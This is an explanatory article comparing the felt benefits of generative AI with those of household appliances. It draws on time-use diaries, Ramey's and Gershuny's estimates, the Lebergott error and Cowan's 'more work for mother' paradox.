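# The felt benefits of AI compared with those of household appliances

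## What counts as a welfare gain and how it is measured

Household appliances such as washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners spread through homes in rich countries during the twentieth century and took over much of the heaviest domestic work. Economists and journalists often cite them as technologies that clearly improved ordinary life. Many people now judge generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request, by the same standard, and its makers promise gains at least as large. Whether the comparison favours AI depends largely on what counts as a gain. A machine can save hours on a chore without increasing anyone's free time, and people may be unwilling to give up a product that has barely changed their daily lives.

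### The washing machine as a yardstick

Before the current AI boom, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the washing machine had changed the world more than the internet. The review in Prospect's *Capitalism in question* (2010) counted this claim among the book's provocations. In an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, Chang said that appliances cut housework and helped to end domestic service as an occupation. Women took paid jobs, and a woman with her own income could credibly threaten to leave a partner who treated her badly. He said the internet's economic effect, by contrast, was "mainly in the area of leisure".

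Chang also thought that people exaggerate how much faster the internet made things. The telegraph cut the time for a message to cross the Atlantic from two or three weeks to 20 or 30 minutes. The internet cut the time for sending a few pages from 30 seconds by fax to about two seconds, a factor of 15. (He put the telegraph's factor at 2,000 to 3,000. His own figures give something nearer 1,000, which is still plenty for his argument.)

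When Chang argued that the washing machine had changed the world more than the internet, he meant it as shorthand: "it's piped water, electricity, irons and so on". Even the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted the claim on that reading in *23 Things We're Telling You About Capitalism IV*. The economist Ruth Lea, whose view appears in The Independent's *Free market has turned us into 'Matrix' drones*, thought the internet had probably changed the world more. This disagreement is hard to settle because "changed the world" is not a quantity. Chang was thinking of paid work and bargaining power within marriage. His position was easier to defend when the interviewer for Gulf News' *Radical ideas, pragmatic approach* asked him to choose which to give up, and he said he would "certainly throw away the internet". Economists now ask thousands of people much the same question,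 with a sum of money attached.

Hans Rosling, the Swedish physician and statistician, argued for the value of the washing machine in a 2010 talk, which Amara's *The magic washing machine* gives in full. He was four when his mother loaded her first machine, after years of saving. His grandmother, who had heated water with firewood and washed by hand for seven children, sat and watched the whole wash cycle. His mother then told him that they could go to the library. She read to him, read novels herself and learned English. "You get books out of the machines," Rosling said. He estimated that two billion people had access to a washing machine and five billion did not. When he questioned students who worried about the environment, some proudly said that they did without a car, but none said that they washed their jeans and bedsheets by hand.

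The story of the library shows only how one family spent the time. The show of hands is informal but better evidence, because people declined to give something up even when they had a principle at stake.

Writers on AI have since used both men's arguments to support opposite conclusions. In *AI’s Impact Looks More Like The Washing Machine Than Like The Internet*, a post on a software company's blog, van der Westhuizen (2025) applied Chang's claim directly to AI. English (2026) argued in *We Need Rosie from the Jetsons, Not Another Chatbot* that the inventions that did most for ordinary people took over unpaid work, and that people are still waiting for the next one. *L’intelligenza artificiale non “libererà” il nostro tempo*, an article in the Italian newspaper Domani, predicts that AI will not free our time because the washing machine did not. The sociologist Allison Daminger compared old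 advertising slogans such as "Wash without work" with the hopes for ChatGPT. She wrote in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the dispute over whether appliances saved time seems to depend on how one defines housework.

### Home production and GDP

Economists still use Margaret Reid's 1934 definition of home production as unpaid activities that members of a household carry on for themselves and that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services". An activity counts if the household could buy the result or delegate the task to an outsider. Cooking, laundry, cleaning, childcare and shopping therefore count, but sleeping and watching television do not, since nobody can do them on another person's behalf. Appliances directly affect only the core housework of cooking, washing up, laundry and cleaning, so a researcher who counts core housework alone can reach a different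 answer from one who counts all home production.

Some activities are hard to classify under Reid's test. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, adopted the test and left out gardening and playing with children. She included care for relatives who live elsewhere because the American surveys of 1965 to 1985 had combined it with care inside the home. She estimated that subtle differences in classification could change the totals by a couple of hours a week. Early studies already counted household management, so Reid's test covers planning meals and comparing prices, which are among the few chores a chatbot can take on.

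Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value, at market prices, of the goods and services a country produces in a year. It leaves out unpaid work, which has no price. A dinner made by a hired cook adds the cook's wages and the ingredients to GDP, while the same dinner made by a parent adds only the ingredients. In the early twentieth century, many middle-class American families sent their washing out or paid a laundress. A family that bought a washing machine and let the laundress go added one purchase to GDP but removed a stream of wages, even though it had at least as many clean clothes as before.

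AI can produce the same effect. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring a human. When the AI tool is free, the fee the person would have charged disappears from the accounts, whatever the quality of the AI's help.

### Four measures and their blind spots

Since GDP is a poor guide here, researchers use other measures. The most concrete is task time, which is how long one load of washing or one letter takes with and without the machine. Good trials are rare. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, describe one from 1945–46, in which the Rural Electrification Authority timed 12 farm wives doing their laundry and measured their walking with pedometers. The published account gives details for only one of them, a Mrs Verett. A 38-pound load took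 her about four hours to wash without electricity and 41 minutes with it. Her ironing time for the load fell from four and a half hours to one and three quarters, and the distance she walked while washing fell from 3,181 feet to 332. These figures may understate the change from the scrubboard, because she already had a petrol-driven washer when she was timed without electricity.

Measuring welfare gains by the time saved per task ignores changes in how much of the task people do. Harford (2026), in *Liberated by technology (again)*, explains this with the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly people respond when something becomes cheaper or easier. People washed clothes far more often once it became easy, but they had no reason to wash more dishes. So the dishwasher probably saved more effort per household than the washing machine, even though it saves less per load.

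This is why economists also look at total time freed, the change in a person's hours across all tasks. Theory does not say which way it should go. In Ramey's model a household makes home goods C from appliances K and hours of housework N:

C = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight on appliances, and ρ determines how easily appliances can replace hours of housework. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, ε = 1/(1 − ρ). If appliances get cheaper and ε is above 1, machines replace labour readily and the household moves hours from housework to paid work. If ε is exactly 1, the split between housework and paid work does not change. If ε is below 1, each machine still needs someone to run it, and the household ends up with more home goods and more hours of housework. The extra housework can be a rational choice, because a family may prefer clean sheets to spare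 time.

Total time is an imperfect measure of welfare because it treats all hours alike. It counts an hour at a scrubboard the same as an hour of sorting and folding, and it doesn't reflect whether a shirt comes out grey or white. A household's total can also stay the same when work shifts from one person to another.

Consumer surplus, the value a user gets from a good beyond what he or she pays for it, avoids some of these problems. It is usually measured by willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something he or she already has. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth* asked Americans whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. People who give up a paid service also stop paying for it and will allow for that when they answer, so the sum they would accept already excludes the price.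 Multiplying the average WTA by the number of users gives a national total, which for generative AI rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion a year later.

Such a total partly reflects who the users are, because people with high incomes can afford to hold out for a larger payment. In the Stanford data, the average is far above the median, which suggests that a small group of users gets much of the value. The method also leaves out people who are harmed by a technology they don't use, such as a laundress who loses work to the washing machine. And it measures what users would lose by giving up the technology now, after arranging their lives around it, which may differ from what they gained when it arrived.

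The remaining measure is felt benefit, the improvement that people report or experience in daily life. There is little evidence of it for appliances. In the 1920s, according to Ramey, 55% of farm wives said that they enjoyed cooking the most and 13% said caring for children, while laundry and cleaning ranked lowest. People gave much the same ranking in 1985. The washing machine and the vacuum cleaner were therefore at least aimed at the chores people enjoyed least. But the surveys measured only how people felt about the chores, not whether having a machine made them happier. The evidence on AI has a similar gap. In the Census Bureau survey, 42% reported a boost to their productivity, which concerns output rather than felt benefit.

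The four measures can give very different results, as an invented household shows. Anna washes her family's clothes by hand once a week, which takes four hours. She buys a machine that cuts her work to 40 minutes a load. Within a year the children expect a clean shirt every day, and she runs six loads a week, which again takes four hours. She says she would accept $100 to give up the machine for a month, since washing by hand at the new standard would take her 24 hours a week. She rates her satisfaction with her week at six out of ten, the same as before she bought the machine. The family also buys a television, which doesn't shorten any chores, but everyone enjoys the evenings more.

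| Measure | Washing machine | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | 3 h 20 min less per load | No chore shortened |
| Total time freed | None | None |
| Willingness to accept, one month | $100 | $50 |
| Felt benefit | None reported | Better evenings |

An engineer would call Anna's machine a great success, while a researcher who looked only at her weekly hours would call it a failure, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The $100 is the figure most likely to mislead, because much of it comes from the extra washing she took on after buying the machine.

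### Diaries and recall

Estimates of total time also depend on how researchers collect the data. The easier method is to ask people to recall how much time they usually spend on housework in a week. Time diaries take more work because people record what they do throughout the day, typically in intervals of five to fifteen minutes.

Ramey cites several recall studies in which people's estimates for their weekly activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours. A week has 168 hours, so they overstated the total by 11% to 49%. If people inflate every activity in the same proportion, someone who reports 40 hours of housework really does between 27 and 36, a range wider than many of the changes researchers are trying to detect. Part of the excess presumably comes from counting the same hour twice, as when a parent cooks while minding a child. A diary that records only the main activity at any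 time cannot total more than 24 hours a day, and studies that compare the methods find diaries the most accurate for housework.

Diaries also have weaknesses, mostly to do with who kept them. No American time-use study had a nationally representative sample until 1965. One of the earliest surveys, from 1912 to 1914, covered 60 Pennsylvania families, who all lived in houses and had incomes of at least $1,000 a year. Only 12 of the families kept records, and the rest relied on memory. Ramey had thousands of diaries from the 1920s onwards and adjusted the results for the age, education and number of children of the women who kept them, so her figures for housewives are fairly reliable. Her figures for men, children and employed women are based on far fewer studies.

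*Appliances and their impact* points out that the researchers who argued over whether appliances saved time had no direct data on which households owned them. They used the year as a proxy, since later households owned more appliances. A change in hours of housework over the years might therefore be due to appliances, but it might equally be due to smaller families or more schooling. The Australian time-use survey of 1997 is a rare official source that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they had at home.

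AI research has better data on who uses the technology and weaker data on time. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which follows American use of generative AI, bases its estimates of time saved on survey answers. Those answers are closer to recall than to diary entries, so the lesson of the 250-hour week also applies to them.

### How fast each technology spread

A technology can only improve lives in the homes that have it, and appliances took decades to spread. Greenwood and colleagues report that in 1900, 98% of American households washed their clothes on a 12-cent scrubboard. In 1890 only 24% of homes had running water, which an automatic washer needs. By the 1920s about a third of households had a washer or a vacuum cleaner, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015). Refrigerators were rarer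 then but common 20 years later. Dishwashers spread much more slowly. Josephine Cochrane patented the first effective one in 1886, and a century later fewer than half of American homes had one. Richer families bought each appliance first, and poorer ones followed as prices fell.

Generative AI has spread much faster. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a series compiled from a national survey, shows that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in the third quarter of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The share was 55.9% at the end of 2025 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The Harvard tracker, which draws on the same survey, puts it at 60.8% for August 2026, a dip too small to mean much. At work, generative AI reached about 44% adoption in a third of the time that personal computers took.

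Other surveys produce different figures, mostly because their questions differ. In February 2026, about half of all adults, including those over 64, said they ever use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In May, Edison Research found that 65% of respondents had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52% in February, as PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports. That 13-point rise in three months is hard to reconcile with the steady climb in the longer series. The highest figure comes from an industry association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which found that 75% of adults have used generative AI at some time and 30% use it daily, according to Wham's *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (2026).

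The Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, which is probably the closest match to asking whether a household owns an appliance. In June 2025, 57% of households said yes. Here too, use was more common among richer households, at 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more and 40.2% of those with incomes under $25,000.

Even this comparison favors AI. A family that bought a washing machine in 1925 had saved for it, needed electricity to run it, and then used it every week. Phone owners can try a chatbot for free, and one question in two months counts as use. By the stricter standard of daily use, which 30% of adults meet, generative AI in late 2026 is roughly where the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner were in the 1920s. It got there in four years, but speed on its own is weak evidence of benefit, since radios and televisions also spread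 through homes faster than the machines that did the housework.

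## How much housework time appliances saved

Appliances could save most of the time spent on a single chore. In the Rural Electrification Authority's laundry trial of 1945–46, Mrs Verett took 8 hours 30 minutes to wash and iron a 38-pound load without electricity, and 2 hours 26 minutes with it. She saved 6 hours 4 minutes, or 71%, nearly half of it from ironing. She also walked about a mile less.

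It is less clear how she washed clothes before. She already owned a petrol-driven washer, but *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) calls the four-hour wash "handwashing". If she did wash that load by hand, she herself saved less time than the figures suggest. The "after" figure also reflects more than the new washer, because she got a dryer, an electric iron and a water system with a heater at the same time. A family that bought only the washer and still heated water on the stove would presumably have saved much less.

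Still, six hours a week was more than a tenth of what American housewives then spent on all home production. If machines had anything like this effect in millions of homes, time diaries ought to show it.

### Vanek's finding

The early diaries exist largely because of the Purnell Act of 1925, which funded studies of how American women, especially farm women, spent their time. More than 3,000 housewives wrote down what they did around the clock for seven days. In an article quoted on the US Department of Agriculture's library website, Hildegarde Kneeland questioned whether homemaking could be called part-time work. She reported that the women spent an average of slightly over 51 hours a week on it, and that a third spent more than 56.

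For her doctoral dissertation, Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with the 1965 national survey. She found that full-time housewives in the mid-1960s spent slightly more time on home production than housewives had in the 1920s. Her 1974 Scientific American article, *Time Spent in Housework*, brought the result to a wide public. Women with paid jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had, but those without paid jobs did just as much. Between the 1920s and the mid-1960s, electricity, running water and most of the familiar appliances had reached most American homes.

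Some economists dismissed the comparison because the early samples did not represent the country. Glen Cain suggested that the busiest women had been too busy to keep a diary, which would make the 1920s figures too low. Ramey answers that busier people are more likely to complete time-use surveys. She also points out that the early studies differ little. Apart from two small outliers, they range from 47 to 56.5 hours, with no clear difference between farm and town or between the 1920s and the 1950s.

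The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made this constancy famous in *More Work for Mother* (1983). She argued that machines had removed drudgery and raised standards without shortening the housewife's week. In Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, she put the average week at 50 to 60 hours both early in the century and half a century later. By her figures, laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. So if other women also saved Mrs Verett's six hours on laundry, the saving does not appear in the total time spent on it.

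### Ramey's estimates

Vanek's result covers only housewives and starts in the 1920s. Ramey extended the estimates back to 1900 and forward to 2005, and added the rest of the population.

| Home production, hours a week | 1900 | 1965 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Women aged 18–64 without a paid job | 54.9 | 51.6 | 39.1 |
| Women aged 18–64 with a paid job | 14.3 | 26.8 | 24.5 |
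| Men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Everyone aged 18–64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 23.2 |
| Whole population, children included | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

The time women spent on home production fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by almost 12 more by 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the whole period. Averaged across people of all ages, home production rose by about two hours a week over the century, even as washing machines became common.

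The average per person would have risen even if nobody had changed their habits, because children do very little housework and their share of the population fell from 40% in 1900 to 25% in 2005. Among adults alone, the average fell by about an hour. Hours per household fell by 38%, but the number of people in a household fell by 44%. None of these measures shows a large saving.

The 1900 figure for employed women, 14 hours, also looks odd because it is far below any later figure. Most employed women were then single, and more than 90% of single employed women lived with relatives or as boarders, so a mother or landlady did their cooking and washing. Ramey estimates that they did seven hours of housework a week themselves, about as much as high school girls.

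There were no usable diaries from 1900, so Ramey had to work backwards from a study of the 1920s, whose author, Maud Wilson, had published hundreds of tables on Oregon housewives. From 442 of these women Ramey estimated an equation for a married housewife's weekly hours:

Hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is aged one to five) + 6.1 (if she had only elementary schooling)

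Ramey then entered the national averages for each census year into the equation, which gives 58 hours for married housewives in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. Almost four hours of that 5.5-hour drop come from the schooling term, and for 1900 she had to assume the level of schooling, placing 95% of housewives in the elementary group. The early part of her series is therefore a projection that is quite sensitive to the schooling assumption.

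The equation does not include appliances, so none of the decline it projects can be due to them. Comparing its projections with later surveys therefore tests whether appliances saved time. If machines had cut housework between the 1920s and the 1960s, housewives in 1965 should have worked far fewer hours than an equation from the 1920s predicts. They worked 51.8 hours, within an hour of the projection for 1960. Ramey also ran the test in reverse. An equation fitted to the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's housewives, who had recorded 52.7. For the years before the 1920s, the main check is the Pennsylvania survey of 1912–14. The housewives' own estimates in that survey averaged 56 hours, compared with Ramey's projection of 56.7 for 1910.

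Horrell and Humphries (2026), in *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’*, find that ordinary women's hours of domestic labour in Britain rose substantially between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. The time spent on housework before appliances therefore changed over the period, rather than staying at some very high level that machines then reduced.

In America, married housewives' weekly housework fell sharply after 1965, from 51.8 hours to 43.5 in ten years, and then hardly changed. Smaller families and more schooling explain little of the drop, since seven hours of it remain after Ramey adjusts for them. Laundry and other care of clothing accounted for three of those seven hours, cooking and washing up for two, and cleaning for only half an hour.

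The timing makes it hard to credit the washing machine or the vacuum cleaner with the time saved. Cowan reports that 52% of households owned or had indoor access to an electric washer by 1941, and that 70% of homes had a vacuum cleaner by 1960. Ramey wonders whether frozen TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester, which needed no ironing, saved more time than the older machines. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement, and leaves the question open.

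### The Lebergott error

Many economists believed housework time had fallen much more. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' weekly housework dropped by about 42 hours between 1900 and 1966, seven times Ramey's figure for 1900 to 1965. His total leaves out family care, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Ramey checked his two sources and found that neither supported his estimate.

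One source was the Pennsylvania survey, which John Leeds carried out for a dissertation published in 1917. Leeds printed two tables on consecutive pages. The first gave the housewife's own time, 56 hours a week, and the second gave the total for everyone who worked in the house, including relatives and hired help, 102 hours. Lebergott presented the figures from the second table as the housewife's, which is how he arrived at more than 40 hours a week just for preparing meals and clearing up.

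His other source was a 1904 book by the social activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, which described a 12-hour working day with six hours of cooking. Gilman had made up these numbers for a hypothetical example.

Counting a maid's hours as home production also counts them twice, because the national accounts already include her paid work. Families who could afford a maid were unusual. In the diaries of the 1920s and 1930s, highly educated city households, three-quarters of which had hired help, did 20 more hours of home production a week than rural households, most of which had none. The city families had bigger houses and higher standards, and Lebergott's method attributed all this labour to the ordinary housewife.

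The larger table still has some merit. If a family buys a washing machine and stops paying a laundress, the work of keeping its clothes clean has fallen, even if the wife now spends more time on laundry. Ramey estimates that servants supplied eight hours of work a week per household in 1900 and one by 1950. Her figures for home production leave out this seven-hour reduction in labour. But seven hours is much less than 42, and tighter immigration laws had made servants scarcer regardless of appliances.

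The error persisted at least until 2022, when *quotation of the day 3894* (DBx), a post on an economics blog, reprinted a passage from Lebergott's 1984 book. Lebergott claimed that the time housewives spent preparing meals and cleaning fell from six hours a day to one and a half. Neither number fits the diaries. Full-time housewives in 1965 still spent 26 hours a week on food and cleaning, or about three and three-quarter hours a day.

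### From 58 hours to 18

The best-known claim in this debate is that American housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Adamopoulou and colleagues repeat it, defining housework as meal preparation, laundry and cleaning, and call appliances an "engine of liberation". For both numbers, they cite earlier books and articles by Greenwood, one of the three co-authors, rather than citing a diary or survey directly.

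The series is probably based on Lebergott's estimates. Ramey writes that most researchers who found a large fall in housework before the late 1960s relied only on those estimates, and she names Greenwood and colleagues among the economists whose theories start from such a fall. The series also falls by 40 hours, from 58 to 18, which is close to the 42-hour fall in Lebergott's estimates. This evidence is circumstantial, but the series also disagrees with the diaries when the two are compared directly.

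The series, which falls from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, seems to start with the work of a whole household and end with the work of one person. Housewives in the 1920s recorded 41 to 44 hours a week of cooking, cleaning and care of clothing. If housewives in 1900 did 58 hours each, their hours would have had to fall by about 15 by the 1920s, when most homes still had no washing machine or vacuum cleaner. The 58 hours could be right for a whole household, including daughters and a maid. But 18 hours seems too low for a household in 1975, when a full-time housewife alone still did about 27 hours of these chores, on Ramey's figures. It is more plausible as an average for all women, including those with paid jobs.

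Ramey's estimate for married housewives in 1900 is also 58 hours, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the other figure. Her estimate covers all home production, including childcare and shopping. The equivalent figure for 1975 is 43.5 hours.

Greenwood and Guillaume Vandenbroucke also used the Lynds' study of "Middletown", a pseudonym for Muncie, Indiana. In 1924 the Lynds asked wives there how long their daily housework took. The answers imply that working-class wives spent about six hours a day on meals and routine cleaning, while farm wives who kept diaries in Oregon recorded 3.8 hours. Ramey used a 1978 repeat of the Middletown interviews by other researchers to check whether the method explained the gap. Only 52% of working-class wives then reported less than four hours of housework on a weekday, compared with 77% of mothers without a college degree in the national diaries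 of 1975. The Lynds' way of asking therefore seems to inflate the hours in any decade.

### Cooking, cleaning and the rest

In *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Jonathan Gershuny and Teresa Harms dispute Vanek's conclusion. Vanek had worked from published tables, but many of the original Purnell diaries survived in the US National Archives. Gershuny and Harms went back to these diaries, which still had the women's names and addresses attached. This let them find more than 93% of the diarists in the 1920 or 1930 census and learn about their households. They then compared these women with rural women in later surveys, over a span of 85 years.

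They found that time spent on core housework declined throughout, while time spent on childcare and shopping grew and offset part of the decline. Ramey's breakdown for full-time housewives has the same pattern, even though her total barely changes.

| Housewives, hours a week | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
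| Care and cleaning of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothing care, including sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after family members and others | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Vanek and her critics were therefore partly arguing about different quantities. Housewives in 1965 spent several hours less in the kitchen than those in the 1920s, and about as many hours more shopping, driving and paying bills. Whether their housework had declined depends on whether driving to the supermarket counts as housework. It does under Reid's definition, because someone else could be paid to do it.

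Broken down by task, the figures show little saving from the vacuum cleaner or the washing machine. Cleaning took nine and a half hours a week both before and after most homes got a vacuum cleaner. Care of clothing fell by more than four hours, but that category includes sewing and mending, and Cowan's figure for laundry alone rose slightly. If the two sets of figures are compatible, nearly all of the saving came from needlework, because families bought clothes they had once made and repaired at home. The clear fall in core housework before 1965 was in the kitchen. The food industry accounts for part of that fall, and gas and electric ranges and refrigerators may well account for part of it too.

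Gershuny and Harms also object to comparing housewives in one period with housewives in another. The share of American women aged 18 to 64 without a paid job fell from about three-quarters in the 1920s to under 60% by 1960. Women who had more to do at home, or cared more about doing it well, had more reason to stay there, so the average for this shrinking group can hold steady while the typical woman's housework falls. Family size alone cannot explain the effect, because town housewives in the 1920s and housewives in 1965 had almost the same number of children at home (1.83 and 1.87). Differences in temperament and standards, which no census records, may well play a part.

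To find out what lay behind the trends, Gershuny and Harms used a method called Oaxaca decomposition. It splits the change in average hours H between an early period (0) and a later one (1) into two parts:

H₁ − H₀ = (X₁ − X₀)β₀ + X₁(β₁ − β₀)

X stands for women's average characteristics, such as how many children they have and whether they have a job, and β for the hours of housework that go with each characteristic. The term (X₁ − X₀)β₀ is the change in housework hours that would have happened if the mix of types of women had shifted but each type had kept its old habits. The term X₁(β₁ − β₀) is the change in habits among women of the same type. Most of the historical shift came from this change in habits, and relatively little came from women having fewer children and more paid work.

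Ramey, by contrast, found that family size and schooling could explain all of the decline in housewives' housework time up to 1965. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ramey was explaining total housework time, in which less cooking and more shopping largely offset each other. Gershuny and Harms followed each kind of work separately and continued well past 1965, into the years when the large drop came.

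They attribute the change in habits partly to labour-saving technology, and the method can't support a much stronger claim. Appliances affect the β terms, but so does anything else missing from X, including tinned soup, easy-care fabrics and a greater tolerance of dust.

Later figures also suggest that core housework fell further than home production as a whole. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* reports that the time American women spent on "household management", mostly cooking, cleaning and laundry, fell by 12.4 hours a week between 1965 and 2010. Among employed women it fell by 6.8 hours, compared with 2.3 hours between 1965 and 2005 in Ramey's wider measure.

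### Do owners do less housework?

A more direct approach is to ask whether people who own appliances do less housework than people who don't. Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman did this in *Appliances and their impact*, using the 1997 Australian survey. They found that owning domestic technology rarely reduced women's unpaid working time and was sometimes associated with more of it.

Older American evidence is similar. Vanek and at least five of the original Purnell researchers noticed that women with electricity and plumbing spent as long on housework as women without. In small Mississippi towns in 1943, black and white homemakers both averaged around 53 hours a week, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house. Using data on Oregon housewives, Ramey estimated that electricity and plumbing reduced weekly housework by 0.03 hours. She treats this as no relationship,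 but the standard error is 1.8 hours, so a saving of three and a half hours a week is also consistent with her data.

In *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), a reply to the Australian study, Gershuny argues that Bittman and his co-authors confused differences between people with changes over time. For example, a tumble dryer might save any household two hours a week, but the families who buy dryers might be those with small children and four hours more laundry than average. A survey would then find dryer owners doing two hours more laundry than other people, even though each had saved two hours. Gershuny writes that Bittman and his colleagues knew of this problem but made the mistake anyway. He also disputes their description of the Australian data as a unique opportunity, since many diary studies after 1980 had also recorded household equipment.

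The objection is strong, and it applies equally to the Purnell comparisons and to Mississippi. Families without running water were mostly poor, and Ramey cites evidence that poor families lived in smaller homes, ate more ready-made food and put up with more dirt. They could spend the same 53 hours on housework and get much less done. The objection removes a reason to think that appliances don't save time, but it doesn't prove that they do. Better evidence would come from recording the same household's whole week before and after it bought a machine. The electrification researchers did roughly this with Mrs Verett, but they timed only her laundry.

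### What survives under each definition

Appliances clearly reduced the time needed to do a fixed amount of housework. The laundry trial was small and its baseline is unclear, but the saving of 2 hours 26 minutes is substantial on any plausible reading.

Most of the evidence supports Gershuny and Harms's claim that women's hours of core housework fell a great deal. Up to 1965, the fall among full-time housewives was mainly in cooking. The larger drop came later, when washing machines and vacuum cleaners were already common, and it remains unknown how much of that drop was due to appliances of any kind.

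Vanek's claim that housework time did not fall holds for all home production by full-time housewives between the 1920s and 1965, but not after that. Among all women, home production fell by nearly 18 hours a week from 1900 to 2005. Most of that fall disappears when men are included, and there is none for the population as a whole. Counting the work of paid servants adds about seven hours per household to the fall in the first half of the century. The diaries do not support a fall of 40 hours a week under any of these definitions.

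## Where the saved time went and how living standards changed

Mrs Verett's new equipment saved her six hours on a load of laundry, yet American housewives worked about as long in 1965 as in the 1920s. *Why “More Work for Mother?”* (Mokyr, 2000) calls this mismatch the Cowan paradox, after the historian who made it famous. Ramey sees no paradox, because in her model cheaper appliances cut housework only if they readily replace labour.

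### Why a faster machine may save no time

The household in Ramey's model divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure, and it spends its wages on ordinary goods and appliances. If it chooses the mix that suits it best, the ratio of its paid hours (Nm) to its hours of housework (Nh) is

Nm/Nh = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × (θ/(1 − θ))^ε × (w/q)^(ε − 1)

Here w is the hourly wage and q is the cost of using an appliance. The weights μ and ν show how much the household values bought goods and home goods. As before, θ is the weight on appliances and ε is the elasticity of substitution between appliances and housework. Cheaper appliances raise w/q, which moves hours from the home to the market only if ε is above 1, making the exponent ε − 1 positive.

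A hypothetical household values both kinds of goods equally (μ = ν) and gives appliances and housework equal weight (θ = ½), so the formula simplifies to 1 + 2(w/q)^(ε − 1). If w/q starts at 1 and the household works 60 hours a week in total, it does 45 hours of paid work and 15 of housework, whatever the value of ε. A three-quarters drop in the price of appliances then raises w/q to 4.

| | Housework, hours | Paid work, hours | Home goods (start = 100) |
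|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price drop | 15 | 45 | 100 |
| After, if ε = 1.5 | 10 | 50 | 225 |
| After, if ε = 1 | 15 | 45 | 200 |
| After, if ε = 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 178 |

When machines replace people easily (ε = 1.5), the household buys so many that it spends a third more on appliances, despite the lower price. It does five hours less housework and five hours more paid work, and spends all the extra wages on the machines. When each machine still needs someone to run it (ε = 0.5), housework rises by five hours, because home goods now cost less and the family wants a lot more of them. Leisure stays the same in both cases because of the preferences Ramey assumes, so the household benefits by having roughly twice as many home goods.

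Her American data suggest an elasticity of about 0.8, slightly within the range where appliances add to housework. She calls the estimate only suggestive, since two series that both rise for a century can look related when they aren't. But wages rose about sixtyfold relative to appliance prices between 1900 and 2005, while the ratio of paid hours to housework hardly changed, which is roughly what an elasticity near 1 would produce.

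The conclusion depends on the assumptions used. Ramey cites a model by Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan in which better home technology leads people to do more paid work only if goods produced at home and goods bought in the market are complements. AI could also lengthen the workday if it makes tasks easier and people use it to do far more of them.

### Higher standards, lost servants and the car

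Much of the extra output was greater cleanliness, as Cowan described in Invention & Technology. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash the whole shirt. Housewives who had put one fresh sheet on the bed each week, moving the top sheet to the bottom, began to change both. Teenagers began to change their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. If she still spent around six hours a week on it, as Cowan's figures for 1925 and 1964 suggest, each pound took about a tenth of the time it once had, and the family used all the time saved to wash more.

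The vacuum cleaner had a similar effect. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year now vacuumed them every week. Many also moved from small flats to houses, which had more floor to clean.

Cowan attributes higher standards largely to the machines, while Mokyr attributes them to the spread of knowledge about infectious disease. He argues that between 1870 and 1945 this knowledge convinced women that their families' health depended on how much housework they did. The long rise in British women's housework that Horrell and Humphries found is compatible with his explanation, although their period begins well before the germ theory of disease. Both accounts can be true, but only Mokyr's gives a reason to think that time spent on housework would have risen without appliances, in which case they saved time even though the total in the diaries stayed flat.

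Many families also lost the servants who used to do their housework. The number of American household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew from 20.3 million to 24.4 million, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from about 91 to 58. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. One Muncie wife told the Lynds, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

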